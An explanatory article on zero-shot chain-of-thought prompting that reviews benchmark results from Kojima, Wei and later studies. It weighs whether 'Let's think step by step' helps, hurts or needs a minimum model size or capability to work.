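# Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting: when asking a model to think step by step helps, when it hurts, and whether there is a minimum capability

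## What the prompt is and how its effect is measured

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting asks a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The user adds a short instruction to the question, most often "Let's think step by step". "Zero-shot" means that the prompt includes no worked examples, and "chain of thought", or CoT, refers to the written reasoning. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that adding that sentence sharply raised the scores of very large models but barely helped small ones. This suggested that the prompt fails below a minimum capability.

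Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting came before the zero-shot version. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to reason in writing by showing them several solved problems with the working included. Researchers have disagreed ever since about which models benefit from either version. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) collected the published claims, which conflict. According to some, the benefit grows with model size, and according to others, older and smaller models benefit most.

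### Written text as working memory

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes in all the text so far, outputs the next token, and repeats the process with that token added. As a result, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a model prompted for an answer gives one quickly, whether or not it is any good. If a later step requires a subtotal, the model can write it in its reply and use it to produce any later token. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) describes this as "read-write" memory.

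Most current language models are transformers, neural networks with a fixed number of layers, and they run through those layers once for each token they produce. This limits how many operations the model can carry out one after another. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that the network's depth caps the number of serial computations when the model answers at once, and that writing T tokens raises the cap to about T. The limit matters for problems in which many steps depend on the result of the previous one. A standard transformer that answers immediately provably cannot solve some surprisingly simple problems, such as checking whether two points in a graph are connected. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that written steps extend what the network can compute, and that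 how far they extend it depends on the number of steps.

These theorems concern what a transformer could do in principle. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, looked at what one does in practice. They trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to multiply numbers of several digits. Trained to give the product directly, it ran into difficulty at three digits by three and failed completely on larger numbers; trained to write the working, it was nearly perfect. Stripping the words out of the working and leaving only numbers and symbols did no harm. Then they tampered with the working. In one multiplication, 8493 × 7, they changed a carried 2 into a 4, and the model went on to write 59471 where the true product is 59451. It had used the number on the page. (Not always: when multiplying by 1, it sometimes just copied the other number and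 ignored the altered digit.)

Wei and colleagues found related evidence in much larger models. When they had the model print a row of dots before answering, instead of reasoning, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. The same happened when the reasoning came after the answer. So in their tests, extra tokens alone did not explain the benefit; the model had to write out its reasoning before answering. These results don't show which models benefit from the prompt. Zhu and colleagues' small model could use written steps because they had trained it to write good ones for that task, and a one-sentence instruction may not be enough to get a model to write good ones.

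### One problem, four prompts

Kojima and colleagues give a problem that shows the difference. Megan gets 11 pieces of Halloween candy from neighbors and 5 from her older sister. If she eats 8 a day, how long will the candy last? Solving this takes two steps, first adding 11 and 5 to get 16, then dividing by 8 to get 2 days. They asked the question in several ways, using text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions.

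| Prompt | What the model gets besides the question | What it replies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The opening words of an answer | 3 days (wrong) |
| Few-shot, answers only | Eight solved problems, each with its answer alone | 3 days (wrong) |
| Zero-shot CoT | "Let's think step by step." | Adds up 16 pieces, splits them into two days of 8, answers 2 (right) |
| Few-shot CoT | The same eight problems, each with its working | Writes 11 + 5 = 16, then 16 / 8 = 2, answers 2 (right) |

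A direct answer is a reply meant to contain only the final answer. Here the direct answer is wrong, even when the prompt includes eight examples that give only final answers. Both chain-of-thought prompts lead the model to write down the number 16, which leaves only an easy division.

Kojima and colleagues also tried replacing the instruction with irrelevant sentences, such as a remark about having found a good restaurant nearby. The model replied that the candy would last 2.2 days, then gave 2 as its answer, which was scored as correct. Accuracy measures only final answers, and a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. This is one reason to test on hundreds of questions instead of relying on one.

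In 2022, few-shot CoT scored higher than zero-shot CoT, but someone had to write the examples. That advantage has since shrunk. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that for modern models, even improved examples add little or nothing over zero-shot prompting on two mathematics benchmarks. Zero-shot prompting is also a cleaner test of a minimum capability, because the prompt contains no examples from which the model could learn the format or the method.

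### CoT gain

The measure that matters throughout is the CoT gain:

CoT gain = accuracy with chain-of-thought − accuracy with a direct answer

The gain from zero-shot CoT is a model's accuracy with the prompt minus its accuracy with direct answers on the same questions, in percentage points. It is negative when the prompt hurts. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, text-davinci-002 got 10.4% right with direct answers and 40.7% with zero-shot CoT, a gain of 30.3 points. That is roughly 400 more correct answers on the test's 1,319 questions.

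The gain is a net figure, so if the prompt turns 50 wrong answers into right ones and 50 right answers into wrong ones, the gain is zero. The starting score also limits how much the prompt can change the result. A model that gets 3% right with direct answers can lose at most 3 points, and one that gets 95% right can gain at most 5. A floor effect occurs when scores are so close to zero, or to what guessing would yield, that any help or harm from the prompt can't be detected. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is about 25%.

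Length limits can also distort the results. Evaluators usually cap the length of a reply, and a reply with reasoning is far more likely to hit the cap than a bare answer. If the cap cuts the model off before it reaches its answer, correct reasoning counts as a failure. OpenAI advises developers starting out with its current reasoning models to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

A model asked for only the answer may write out reasoning anyway, so Ariel and colleagues distinguish two direct-answer baselines. In the requested baseline, the evaluator asks for the answer alone but does not prevent the model from reasoning. In the forced baseline, the evaluator begins the answer for the model and cuts it off after a few words.

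### Kinds of model

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. The original GPT-3 came in versions from 0.3 to 175 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM went up to 540 billion. This measure is convenient but unreliable. OpenAI published no official size for text-davinci-002, the model behind the 30.3 points above. Kojima and colleagues could only infer from the names of the instruction-following versions that their sizes ranked in the same order as the originals. Some newer models use only some of their parameters at a time. Ariel and colleagues tested one from the Chinese company DeepSeek that has 552 billion parameters in total, of which 8 billion are active for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. An argument about a minimum size has to decide whether such a model counts as large or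 small.

A base model has learned only to continue text, and instruction tuning is further training that teaches it to follow requests. "Let's think step by step" is a request, but a base model may treat it as just another line to continue. In Kojima and colleagues' tests, GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, responded to the sentence by writing "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on past 20, with nothing after any of the labels. Two models of equal size can therefore react differently to the same prompt, depending on what training they received after the initial stage.

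A reasoning model is one whose developer has trained it to reason at length before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for it. OpenAI says this reasoning may run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Users typically do not see all of it. In many of the newest models, reasoning is no longer optional. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set reasoning to "none". Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models on which users cannot turn reasoning off, though Claude Haiku 5.5 still lets them do so at all but the highest effort settings. Anthropic also warns that several models may refuse a prompt that tries to get them to include their internal reasoning in the visible reply. These restrictions make it hard to repeat the 2022 comparison of the same model with and without written reasoning. Most of the evidence on a minimum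 capability therefore comes from models that do not reason by default or that still let users turn reasoning off.

### The recurring benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers or an agreed way of checking them. Six of them come up again and again:

- MultiArith: 600 school arithmetic problems in words, each needing several steps.
- GSM8K: grade-school mathematics in longer word problems, with 1,319 questions in its test set.
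- MATH: problems from mathematics competitions; MATH-500 is a smaller selection from it.
- MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions across many school, university and professional subjects.
- BIG-Bench Hard: 27 tasks made up of logic and language puzzles.
- HumanEval: short programs to write from a description, which the evaluator checks by running them.

Benchmarks differ in how much they depend on ordered steps. A GSM8K problem requires a chain of calculations almost by design. Answering many MMLU questions depends on whether the model has learned a particular fact, and writing out steps does not supply a fact that the model lacks.

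### Three claims that run together

People who speak of a minimum capability for chain-of-thought usually mean one or more of three claims, and often all three. The no-gain claim is that small models get nothing from the prompt. The harm claim is that the prompt makes small models worse. The single-size claim is that the benefit begins at one particular model size.

Wei and colleagues made all three claims within a few lines. They wrote that chain-of-thought prompting does not help small models, that smaller models produced "fluent but illogical chains of thought" and so scored lower than with direct answers, and that gains appear only at around 100 billion parameters. Their experiments used worked examples, so the passage is about few-shot CoT. For zero-shot CoT, Kojima and colleagues reported that the method is "not effective" in smaller models, which is only the no-gain claim. *Towards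 Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, repeated the claim that gains begin at a certain size, with 100 billion parameters as its example. *QuantumBench* (2025) tested zero-shot CoT on ten non-reasoning models with questions from quantum science, and reported that models without enough ability to begin with do not improve much. This last version, based on ability, is more useful. It amounts to a capability threshold, the level of ability above which the CoT gain on a given task is positive or exceeds some stated size.

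Such a threshold is plausible because errors can accumulate across reasoning steps. Suppose a problem takes four steps, and a model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others. At 90% per step, it gets all four right 66% of the time (0.9⁴). At 60% per step, it does so 13% of the time. If both models would answer correctly 20% of the time without reasoning, the prompt raises the stronger model's accuracy by 46 percentage points and lowers the weaker one's by 7. The break-even point is about 67% per step. With eight steps and the same 20% for direct answers, it rises to 82%. This calculation is simplified, since real models catch some of their own errors and direct answers also get worse as problems get longer. Still, it suggests that the threshold varies with the task, which makes the claim of a single model-size threshold harder to defend. Wei and colleagues'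 own results also suggest that the effect depends on the task, since improvements on the easiest one-step arithmetic were very small or negative.

The experiments from 2022 to late 2026 do not test the three claims equally well. On hard arithmetic, small models score near zero with or without reasoning, so a test can support the no-gain claim but can hardly detect harm (a floor effect). Detecting harm takes questions that small models often get right without reasoning. The single-size claim is the easiest to refute and the hardest to establish. One model far below 100 billion parameters that clearly gains is evidence against it, while supporting it would require many families of models, tested on many kinds of task, to start gaining at about the same size.

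## The 2022 experiment on seventeen models

Kojima and colleagues ran most of their GPT-3 tests in April and May 2022. Their best-known results come from one model, text-davinci-002, which answered twelve sets of questions. There is much less evidence for the claim that the prompt does nothing for small models. That claim comes from a separate comparison of seventeen models, most of which answered only one set.

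### Two prompts for each question

The method calls the model twice. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many punches Joe throws in a fight of five three-minute rounds if he throws 25 a minute. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step", placed where the answer would begin. The model continues from there, calculating 75 punches in three minutes and 375 in five rounds.

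For the second call, the evaluator joins the question, the sentence and the model's response, then adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model writes 375. The added phrase depends on the type of question. For multiple choice, it is "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". A short program then takes the first number, capital letter, or yes or no it finds. If the model writes "probably 375 and 376", the program records 375. Few-shot prompts don't need this second call, because the worked examples end in a fixed form that the model copies.

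To get a direct answer, Kojima and colleagues called the model once, with the question followed by "The answer (arabic numerals) is". Ariel and colleagues class this as an "answer cue". It works much like a forced baseline because the program reads only the first number, even if the model goes on writing. For example, when PaLM was asked directly how many cups of feed some chickens still needed, it replied "15 + 25 + 20 = 60". That counts as 15, and the right answer was 20. So on arithmetic, unrequested reasoning can hardly have raised the direct scores.

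Six of the twelve datasets test arithmetic, two common sense, two symbol manipulation and two other kinds of logic puzzle. The seventeen models range from 0.3 to 540 billion parameters. All of them used greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next token, so the same prompt should give the same reply every time. The study omits error bars on the grounds that greedy decoding leaves no randomness. This is true of repeated runs, but a different set of 600 similar questions would still have produced a somewhat different score. Replies were limited to 128 tokens, or 256 for PaLM, which leaves little room for written reasoning.

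### What text-davinci-002 gained and lost

Kojima and colleagues scored nearly every dataset twice, once with phrases fitted to the type of answer, such as "The answer (Yes or No) is", and once with a plain "The answer is". Each pair of figures in the table gives percent accuracy with direct answers, then with zero-shot CoT.

| Dataset | Questions | Fitted phrase | CoT gain | Plain phrase | CoT gain |
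|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq (easy arithmetic) | 508 | 74.6 → 78.0 | +3.4 | 78.7 → 78.7 | 0.0 |
| AddSub (easy arithmetic) | 395 | 72.2 → 69.6 | −2.6 | 77.0 → 74.7 | −2.3 |
| MultiArith | 600 | 17.7 → 78.7 | +61.0 | 22.7 → 79.3 | +56.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 10.4 → 40.7 | +30.3 | 12.5 → 40.5 | +28.0 |
| AQUA-RAT (algebra, five options) | 254 | 22.4 → 33.5 | +11.1 | 22.4 → 31.9 | +9.5 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 1,000 | 58.8 → 62.1 | +3.3 | 58.7 → 63.7 | +5.0 |
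| CommonsenseQA (five options) | 1,221 | 68.8 → 64.6 | −4.2 | 72.6 → 64.0 | −8.6 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 2,290 | 12.7 → 54.8 | +42.1 | 54.3 → 52.3 | −2.0 |
| Date Understanding | 369 | 49.3 → 67.5 | +18.2 | 33.6 → 61.8 | +28.2 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 750 | 31.3 → 52.4 | +21.1 | 29.7 → 52.9 | +23.2 |
| Last Letter Concatenation | 500 | 0.2 → 57.6 | +57.4 | not tested | |
| Coin Flip (yes or no) | 500 | 12.8 → 91.4 | +78.6 | 53.8 → 87.8 | +34.0 |

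The gains on MultiArith and GSM8K are far too large to be due to chance, and they hardly depend on the phrase. PaLM with 540 billion parameters improved by similar amounts, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. On SingleEq and AddSub, where one step is usually enough, written steps could add little. The result on SVAMP is less clear. The paper lists it among the tasks with substantial gains, but the gain was 3.3 points, or 33 questions out of 1,000, and PaLM scored 63.1% with or without the prompt.

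On CommonsenseQA, the prompt lowered the model's accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%, or about 51 fewer correct answers. If the two scores came from separate samples of questions, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. The model answered the same questions both times, which usually makes a gap stronger evidence of a real difference. With the plain phrase, the drop was twice as large, which chance is very unlikely to explain. The clearest harm in the study was therefore to one of its strongest models.

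StrategyQA shows how much a gain can depend on the baseline. Its questions require unstated facts, for example whether JPEG would be a good format for an image of Leonardo's *Vitruvian Man*. Direct answers scored 12.7% with the phrase "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 54.3% with "The answer is", on the same model and questions. Random guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so at 12.7% most replies probably contained no yes or no for the scoring program to find. If so, the 42.1-point gain from the step-by-step prompt came mostly from fixing the answer format. Against the better baseline, the prompt lowers the score by 2 points. Coin Flip, in which the model tracks whether a coin ends up heads after four people flip it or leave it alone, has the same baseline problem, but there the prompt still helps a great deal, by 34 points instead of 79.

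Kojima and colleagues reported both sets of scores and concluded that the prompt does not improve performance on commonsense questions, although StrategyQA showed one of the largest gains in the first set.

### Testing the sentence itself

To see how much the wording matters, Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen openings on MultiArith, again with text-davinci-002. These are twelve of them:

| Opening | Accuracy (%) |
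|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | 55.7 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
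| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |
| (Direct answer) | 17.7 |

The last three openings are unrelated to the problem and average about 15%, slightly below the direct answer. Extra text alone did not help, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' test with dots. The openings that encourage reasoning all helped, with gains ranging from 28 points for "The answer is after the proof" to 61 for the best sentence. The famous wording isn't special, because "First," came within 1.4 points of the best, a difference of about eight questions.

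The study compared different wordings only on text-davinci-002. Since a change of wording can lower that model's score by 33 points, a different sentence might have suited a smaller model better. The study's findings about small models therefore apply only to the one sentence it tested on them.

### How the reasoning went wrong

Kojima and colleagues also read 50 right and 50 wrong MultiArith answers from text-davinci-002. Of the right answers, 47 followed from correct reasoning and three did not. Of the wrong answers, 34 contained a logical mistake, five a commonsense mistake and one a factual mistake. The other ten included replies that restated the question without starting to solve it and at least one that reached the 128-token limit.

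In five of the 50 errors, the model took one step too many. In one problem, fifteen people go to a restaurant where adults pay $5 and children eat free, and eight of the fifteen are children. The model correctly worked out that the seven adults pay $35. Then it wrote "Now we just need to add the two numbers together", added the eight children to the 35 dollars and answered 43. With worked examples in the prompt, this happened in only one of 42 errors, perhaps because the examples show where a solution should stop.

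The same reading of CommonsenseQA replies explains some of the loss on that benchmark. Asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that toy cars are found in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it answered "house". When it answered directly, it had correctly chosen "child's room". In other replies the model could not settle on one option and listed several. The scoring program took the first letter, so it sometimes marked these replies correct. One reply gave the answer as "A, B, C, D, or E" and counted as correct because the right option was A. In 11 of the 50 right answers, the reasoning did not support the answer.

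Kojima and colleagues counted how many of PaLM's answers changed in each direction. On GSM8K, the prompt turned 35.3% of all answers from wrong to right and 4.8% from right to wrong. PaLM had answered only 12.5% of the questions correctly without reasoning, and with the prompt it got nearly four in ten of those wrong. One was about a hiker who covers 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour overall. Answering directly, PaLM correctly said the hiker must walk the rest at 6 miles per hour. With reasoning, it overlooked the time already spent and answered 4. In some of the other cases, PaLM produced only blank lines after the prompt.

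### The scale table

The comparison across model sizes used MultiArith for fourteen models and GSM8K for the three versions of PaLM. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the few-shot prompts contained eight examples.

| Model (MultiArith) | Parameters (billions) | Direct | Zero-shot CoT | CoT gain | Few-shot, answers only | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
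| babbage | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | +0.9 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| curie | 6.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 | +0.8 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| davinci | 175 | 3.3 | 19.0 | +15.7 | 8.1 | 44.3 |
| text-ada-001 | unpublished | 3.7 | 2.0 | −1.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| text-babbage-001 | unpublished | 3.8 | 3.7 | −0.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| text-curie-001 | unpublished | 4.3 | 3.3 | −1.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| text-davinci-001 | unpublished | 8.0 | 47.8 | +39.8 | 14.0 | 36.8 |
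| text-davinci-002 | unpublished | 17.7 | 78.7 | +61.0 | 33.7 | 93.0 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 | −1.0 | | |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.3 | −1.7 | | |
| GPT-J | 6 | 2.7 | 2.5 | −0.2 | | |
| T0 | 11 | 2.8 | 3.2 | +0.4 | | |
| OPT | 13 | 3.7 | 2.2 | −1.5 | | |

| Model (GSM8K) | Parameters (billions) | Direct | Zero-shot CoT | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | +0.3 |
| PaLM | 62 | 7.0 | 10.5 | +3.5 |
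| PaLM | 540 | 12.5 | 43.0 | +30.5 |

On MultiArith, eleven of the fourteen models score between 1% and 5% with direct answers and between 1% and 4% with the step-by-step prompt. The other three, all davinci models, gain 16 to 61 points with the prompt.

The sample replies show how small models responded to the step-by-step prompt. One question asks how many packages of 6 Megan can fill from 68 cupcakes after her brother has eaten 32. GPT-Neo wrote that she put the cupcakes in boxes and put the box in the freezer, then repeated that she took the box out of the freezer until it reached the length limit. T0 wrote only "12", and the original babbage wrote nothing when given a similar problem.

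Some answers counted as wrong even though the model had produced the correct number. OPT wrote that 68 divided by 6 is 17 and that 17 divided by 32 is 6. Both calculations are wrong, but it correctly concluded that Megan can fill 6 packages. When the second prompt asked for the answer, OPT returned no number, so the reply counted as wrong. GPT-2's final answer began "6,8,12,16" and continued in that way without spaces. The first number was correct, but the answer counted as wrong, presumably because the scoring program deletes commas before it looks for a number and so read the whole string as one enormous number. When a model gets only a dozen or two questions right, a few such cases can change its score noticeably.

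### Whether the smallest models got worse

The prompt seems to hurt most of the small models in the table. Eight of the eleven score lower with it, and text-ada-001 falls from 3.7% to 2.0%, losing almost half of its correct answers.

Those percentages represent very few questions. MultiArith has 600, so text-ada-001 got 22 right with direct answers and 12 with the prompt. The total of 600 is consistent with another result in the paper. With worked examples, text-davinci-002 scored 93.0%, and Kojima and colleagues found 42 wrong answers, which is 7% of 600.

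A fair test looks only at the questions on which the outcome changed. The paper doesn't give question-by-question results for this model, so this test assumes that the model answered no question correctly both with and without the prompt. In that case, 22 questions went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. If the prompt had no effect, each of those 34 changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 12 would occur about 12% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so by that standard the result is not evidence of harm.

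The same drop would be more convincing if more questions had been answered correctly both with and without the prompt. If at least seven of the 12 questions had also been right without the prompt, the probability would fall below 5%. But a model that is right 2% to 4% of the time is probably right mostly by luck, and random sets of 22 and 12 questions out of 600 would share only 0.44 questions on average (22 × 12 / 600). Easy questions could raise the overlap somewhat, but an overlap of seven seems unlikely.

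The model text-ada-001 stands out only because it fell furthest. GPT-Neo lost ten questions too, going from 18 to 8, and on the same assumption chance would produce a split that uneven about 8% of the time. Even if the prompt had no effect, there would be a roughly even chance of at least one result like that among eleven small models.

Together, the eleven models gave 192 correct answers out of 6,600 without the prompt and 159 with it, a fall of half a percentage point. Chance would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time, again assuming that the correct answers do not overlap. The calculation also treats the models as independent, although they all answered the same 600 questions. The prompt may have done slight harm, but the data don't establish it.

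For the eleven models as a group, the data nearly rule out an average benefit on MultiArith from the step-by-step prompt. The claim that the prompt does harm remains untested because text-ada-001 had only 3.7 points to lose (a floor effect).

### Size or training

The three davinci models answer 19.0%, 47.8% and 78.7% of the same questions correctly when prompted with the same sentence. No published evidence shows that these models differ greatly in size, as they would have to if parameter count alone explained the gaps.

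OpenAI did not state the sizes of its original GPT-3 models when it began selling access. EleutherAI, a research group, ran the models on five standard measures and compared the scores with those in the GPT-3 paper. The scores of ada, babbage, curie and davinci were close to those of the versions with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, which the group called suggestive but not "ironclad" evidence of their sizes. OpenAI's later index of models, as quoted in the forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, listed davinci at 175 billion, curie at 6.7 billion and babbage at 1 billion, and omitted ada. The sizes of the original models are therefore fairly well established. The only evidence for the sizes of the instruction-following versions is their names, which suggest that text-davinci-001 is as big as davinci.

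If it is, instruction tuning raised the CoT gain from 15.7 to 39.8 points with no change in size. Davinci scored 44.3% when given eight worked examples, so it could already do much of the arithmetic, but it scored less than half that with the sentence alone. Text-davinci-001 did worse than davinci with worked examples, at 36.8%, but much better with the sentence, at 47.8%. The extra training seems to have mostly changed how the model responds to a request and added little to its skill at arithmetic. A capability threshold measured with zero-shot CoT would then depend partly on how well a model follows instructions.

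The step from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002 is harder to interpret. Kojima and colleagues knew that the newer model's fine-tuning data ran to June 2021 and the older one's only to October 2019. OpenAI later listed text-davinci-002 in its GPT-3.5 series, which was trained on both text and program code, as a version of the base model code-davinci-002. The two models therefore differ in their initial training as well as their tuning, and possibly in size. Any of these differences could explain the additional 21 points of gain. This time few-shot CoT improved too, from 36.8% to 93.0%, so text-davinci-002 was clearly better at solving the problems and not just at following the request.

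Text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and the 11-billion-parameter T0 gained nothing, however, even though they were trained to follow instructions. Worked examples did not help the small models much either. The best few-shot CoT score among the six smaller GPT-3 models was curie's 6.3%, so failing to understand the instruction to think step by step was not their only problem. With the training methods of 2022, a model apparently had to be large to benefit on these problems, and its training determined how much it benefited.

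Repeating the comparison on the same models would be difficult. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes it as the replacement for the original davinci and curie, two of the four original GPT-3 models in the comparison.

The table doesn't establish how large a model had to be to benefit. On MultiArith, it has no model of known size between OPT's 13 billion parameters and davinci's 175 billion, so a fitted curve could place the threshold almost anywhere in that range. The only model in the gap, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, was tested on GSM8K, which is harder. Its score rose from 7.0% to 10.5%, roughly 46 more correct answers out of 1,319. Even if it got no question right both with and without the step-by-step prompt, chance would produce a gain that large only about 0.2% of the time. The benefit was small but real, and it appeared well below the 100 billion parameters that Wei and colleagues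 had named for few-shot CoT.

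## The claim that about 100 billion parameters are needed

The figure of 100 billion parameters comes from Wei and colleagues, who tested few-shot CoT. They prompted models from five families with eight solved problems, once with the working and once with only the answers. The table shows their results on GSM8K, in percent. LaMDA and UL2 are Google models, and Codex is an OpenAI model for writing code. The sizes of the four GPT-3 models are presumed.

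| Model | Parameters (billions) | Few-shot, answers only | Few-shot CoT | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 2 | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| text-ada-001 | 0.35 | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| text-babbage-001 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| text-curie-001 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
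| text-davinci-002 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| UL2 | 20 | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| Codex | unpublished | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |

These figures don't show a dividing line at 100 billion parameters. PaLM gained 20 points at 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA gained 2.5 at 68 billion. On MultiArith, the same LaMDA model went from 8.7% to 32.4%. "About 100 billion" was at best a loose description of where large gains began. The GPT-3 rows also don't isolate the effect of size, because the three small models belong to the 001 series and the large one is the newer text-davinci-002, which was trained differently. Wei and colleagues called the benefit "emergent", meaning that it could not be predicted from the scores of small models, but other researchers have since disputed this.

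The evidence of harm is much stronger here than in the zero-shot experiment. All seven models below 10 billion parameters scored lower with the working. Text-ada-001 fell from about 29 correct answers to 7. Even if it got no question right both times, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 0.03% of the time. On problems that need a single operation, text-curie-001 started high enough for a drop to show, and it fell from 13.5% to 3.9%.

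Small models scored poorly partly because their reasoning was "fluent but illogical", but Wei and colleagues noticed that they also often repeated themselves or wandered off topic and never reached an answer that the scoring program could read. On AQUA-RAT, the smallest LaMDA model's accuracy fell from 23.5% to 8.3% with chain-of-thought prompting. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, so the model can't have picked an option on many of the questions.

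Weak arithmetic was another cause. When a calculator redid the arithmetic in UL2's written equations, the model's score on SVAMP rose from 12.5% to 28.3%, so many of its solutions were sound except for the arithmetic. On GSM8K, where the problems are longer, the score rose only from 4.4% to 6.9%, so the reasoning itself usually failed there.

A model can benefit from writing out its reasoning even if that reasoning is unreliable. Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and found that the model had misunderstood the question in 20 and left out steps in 18. Asked how many 6-inch pieces Tracy gets from a 4-foot wire, it multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest PaLM first converted 4 feet to 48 inches and answered 8. The smaller model still scored 20 points higher when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

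### From worked examples to one sentence

These results carry over only partly to zero-shot prompts, because a model in 2022 that gained from few-shot CoT might gain very little from zero-shot CoT. On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 gained 31.3 points with worked examples and almost as much, 30.3 points, with "Let's think step by step" in Kojima and colleagues' test. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM gained 20.3 points with examples but 3.5 with the instruction. The examples showed that model how to set out a solution, which it apparently could not do well from an instruction alone.

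The harm to small models is even less certain to occur with zero-shot prompting. Eight worked examples push a small model to imitate a format that it can't fill with sensible steps, whereas a one-sentence instruction may have no effect on it.

In newer models, the difference between zero-shot and few-shot CoT has mostly disappeared, at least in mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* compared the two on GSM8K and the 5,000 test problems of MATH, using models that included Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Part of the apparent advantage of worked examples came from a scoring error. Models were prompted to put the answer in a box, but common evaluation software took the last number in the reply, so it marked some correct zero-shot answers as wrong. Models with examples to copy more often ended their replies with the answer. With the scoring fixed, zero-shot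 CoT matched or beat few-shot CoT in most of the paper's comparisons on strong models.

Size alone did not determine whether examples helped a model. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion did best without them. Two older models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and the original Qwen, did clearly better with them, as did Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The stronger Qwen2.5 models seemed to make little use of the examples, since replacing half of the examples' tokens with "XXX" hardly changed their accuracy in most tests.

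Every prompt in that study asked for step-by-step reasoning, so we can't calculate the gain from CoT over direct answers. But the study shows that some models with only a few billion parameters can now do from an instruction what the 62-billion-parameter PaLM needed examples to do.

### A threshold at 1.6 billion parameters

Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, looked for a threshold among much smaller models and placed it at about 1.6 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models with 0.1 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts with worked examples that included the reasoning. The models answered CommonsenseQA questions and wrote short logical proofs about invented creatures. In one task, a model had to prove that Wren is transparent, given that sterpuses are transparent and Wren is a sterpus. The smallest GPT-2 ended its proof by repeating that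 Wren is a sterpus.

The figure of 1.6 billion depends mainly on two models. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 XL, with 1.54 billion parameters, scored 19.6%, about what guessing among five options would give. Stable LM 2, with 1.64 billion, scored 43.0%. A 7% difference in size is unlikely to explain a 23-point gap. GPT-2, from 2019, was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, whereas Stable LM 2, from 2024, was trained on a much wider mix that included mathematics and code. The OpenELM models, which go up to 3 billion parameters, did not follow the pattern, as Hsiao and Dutta acknowledge.

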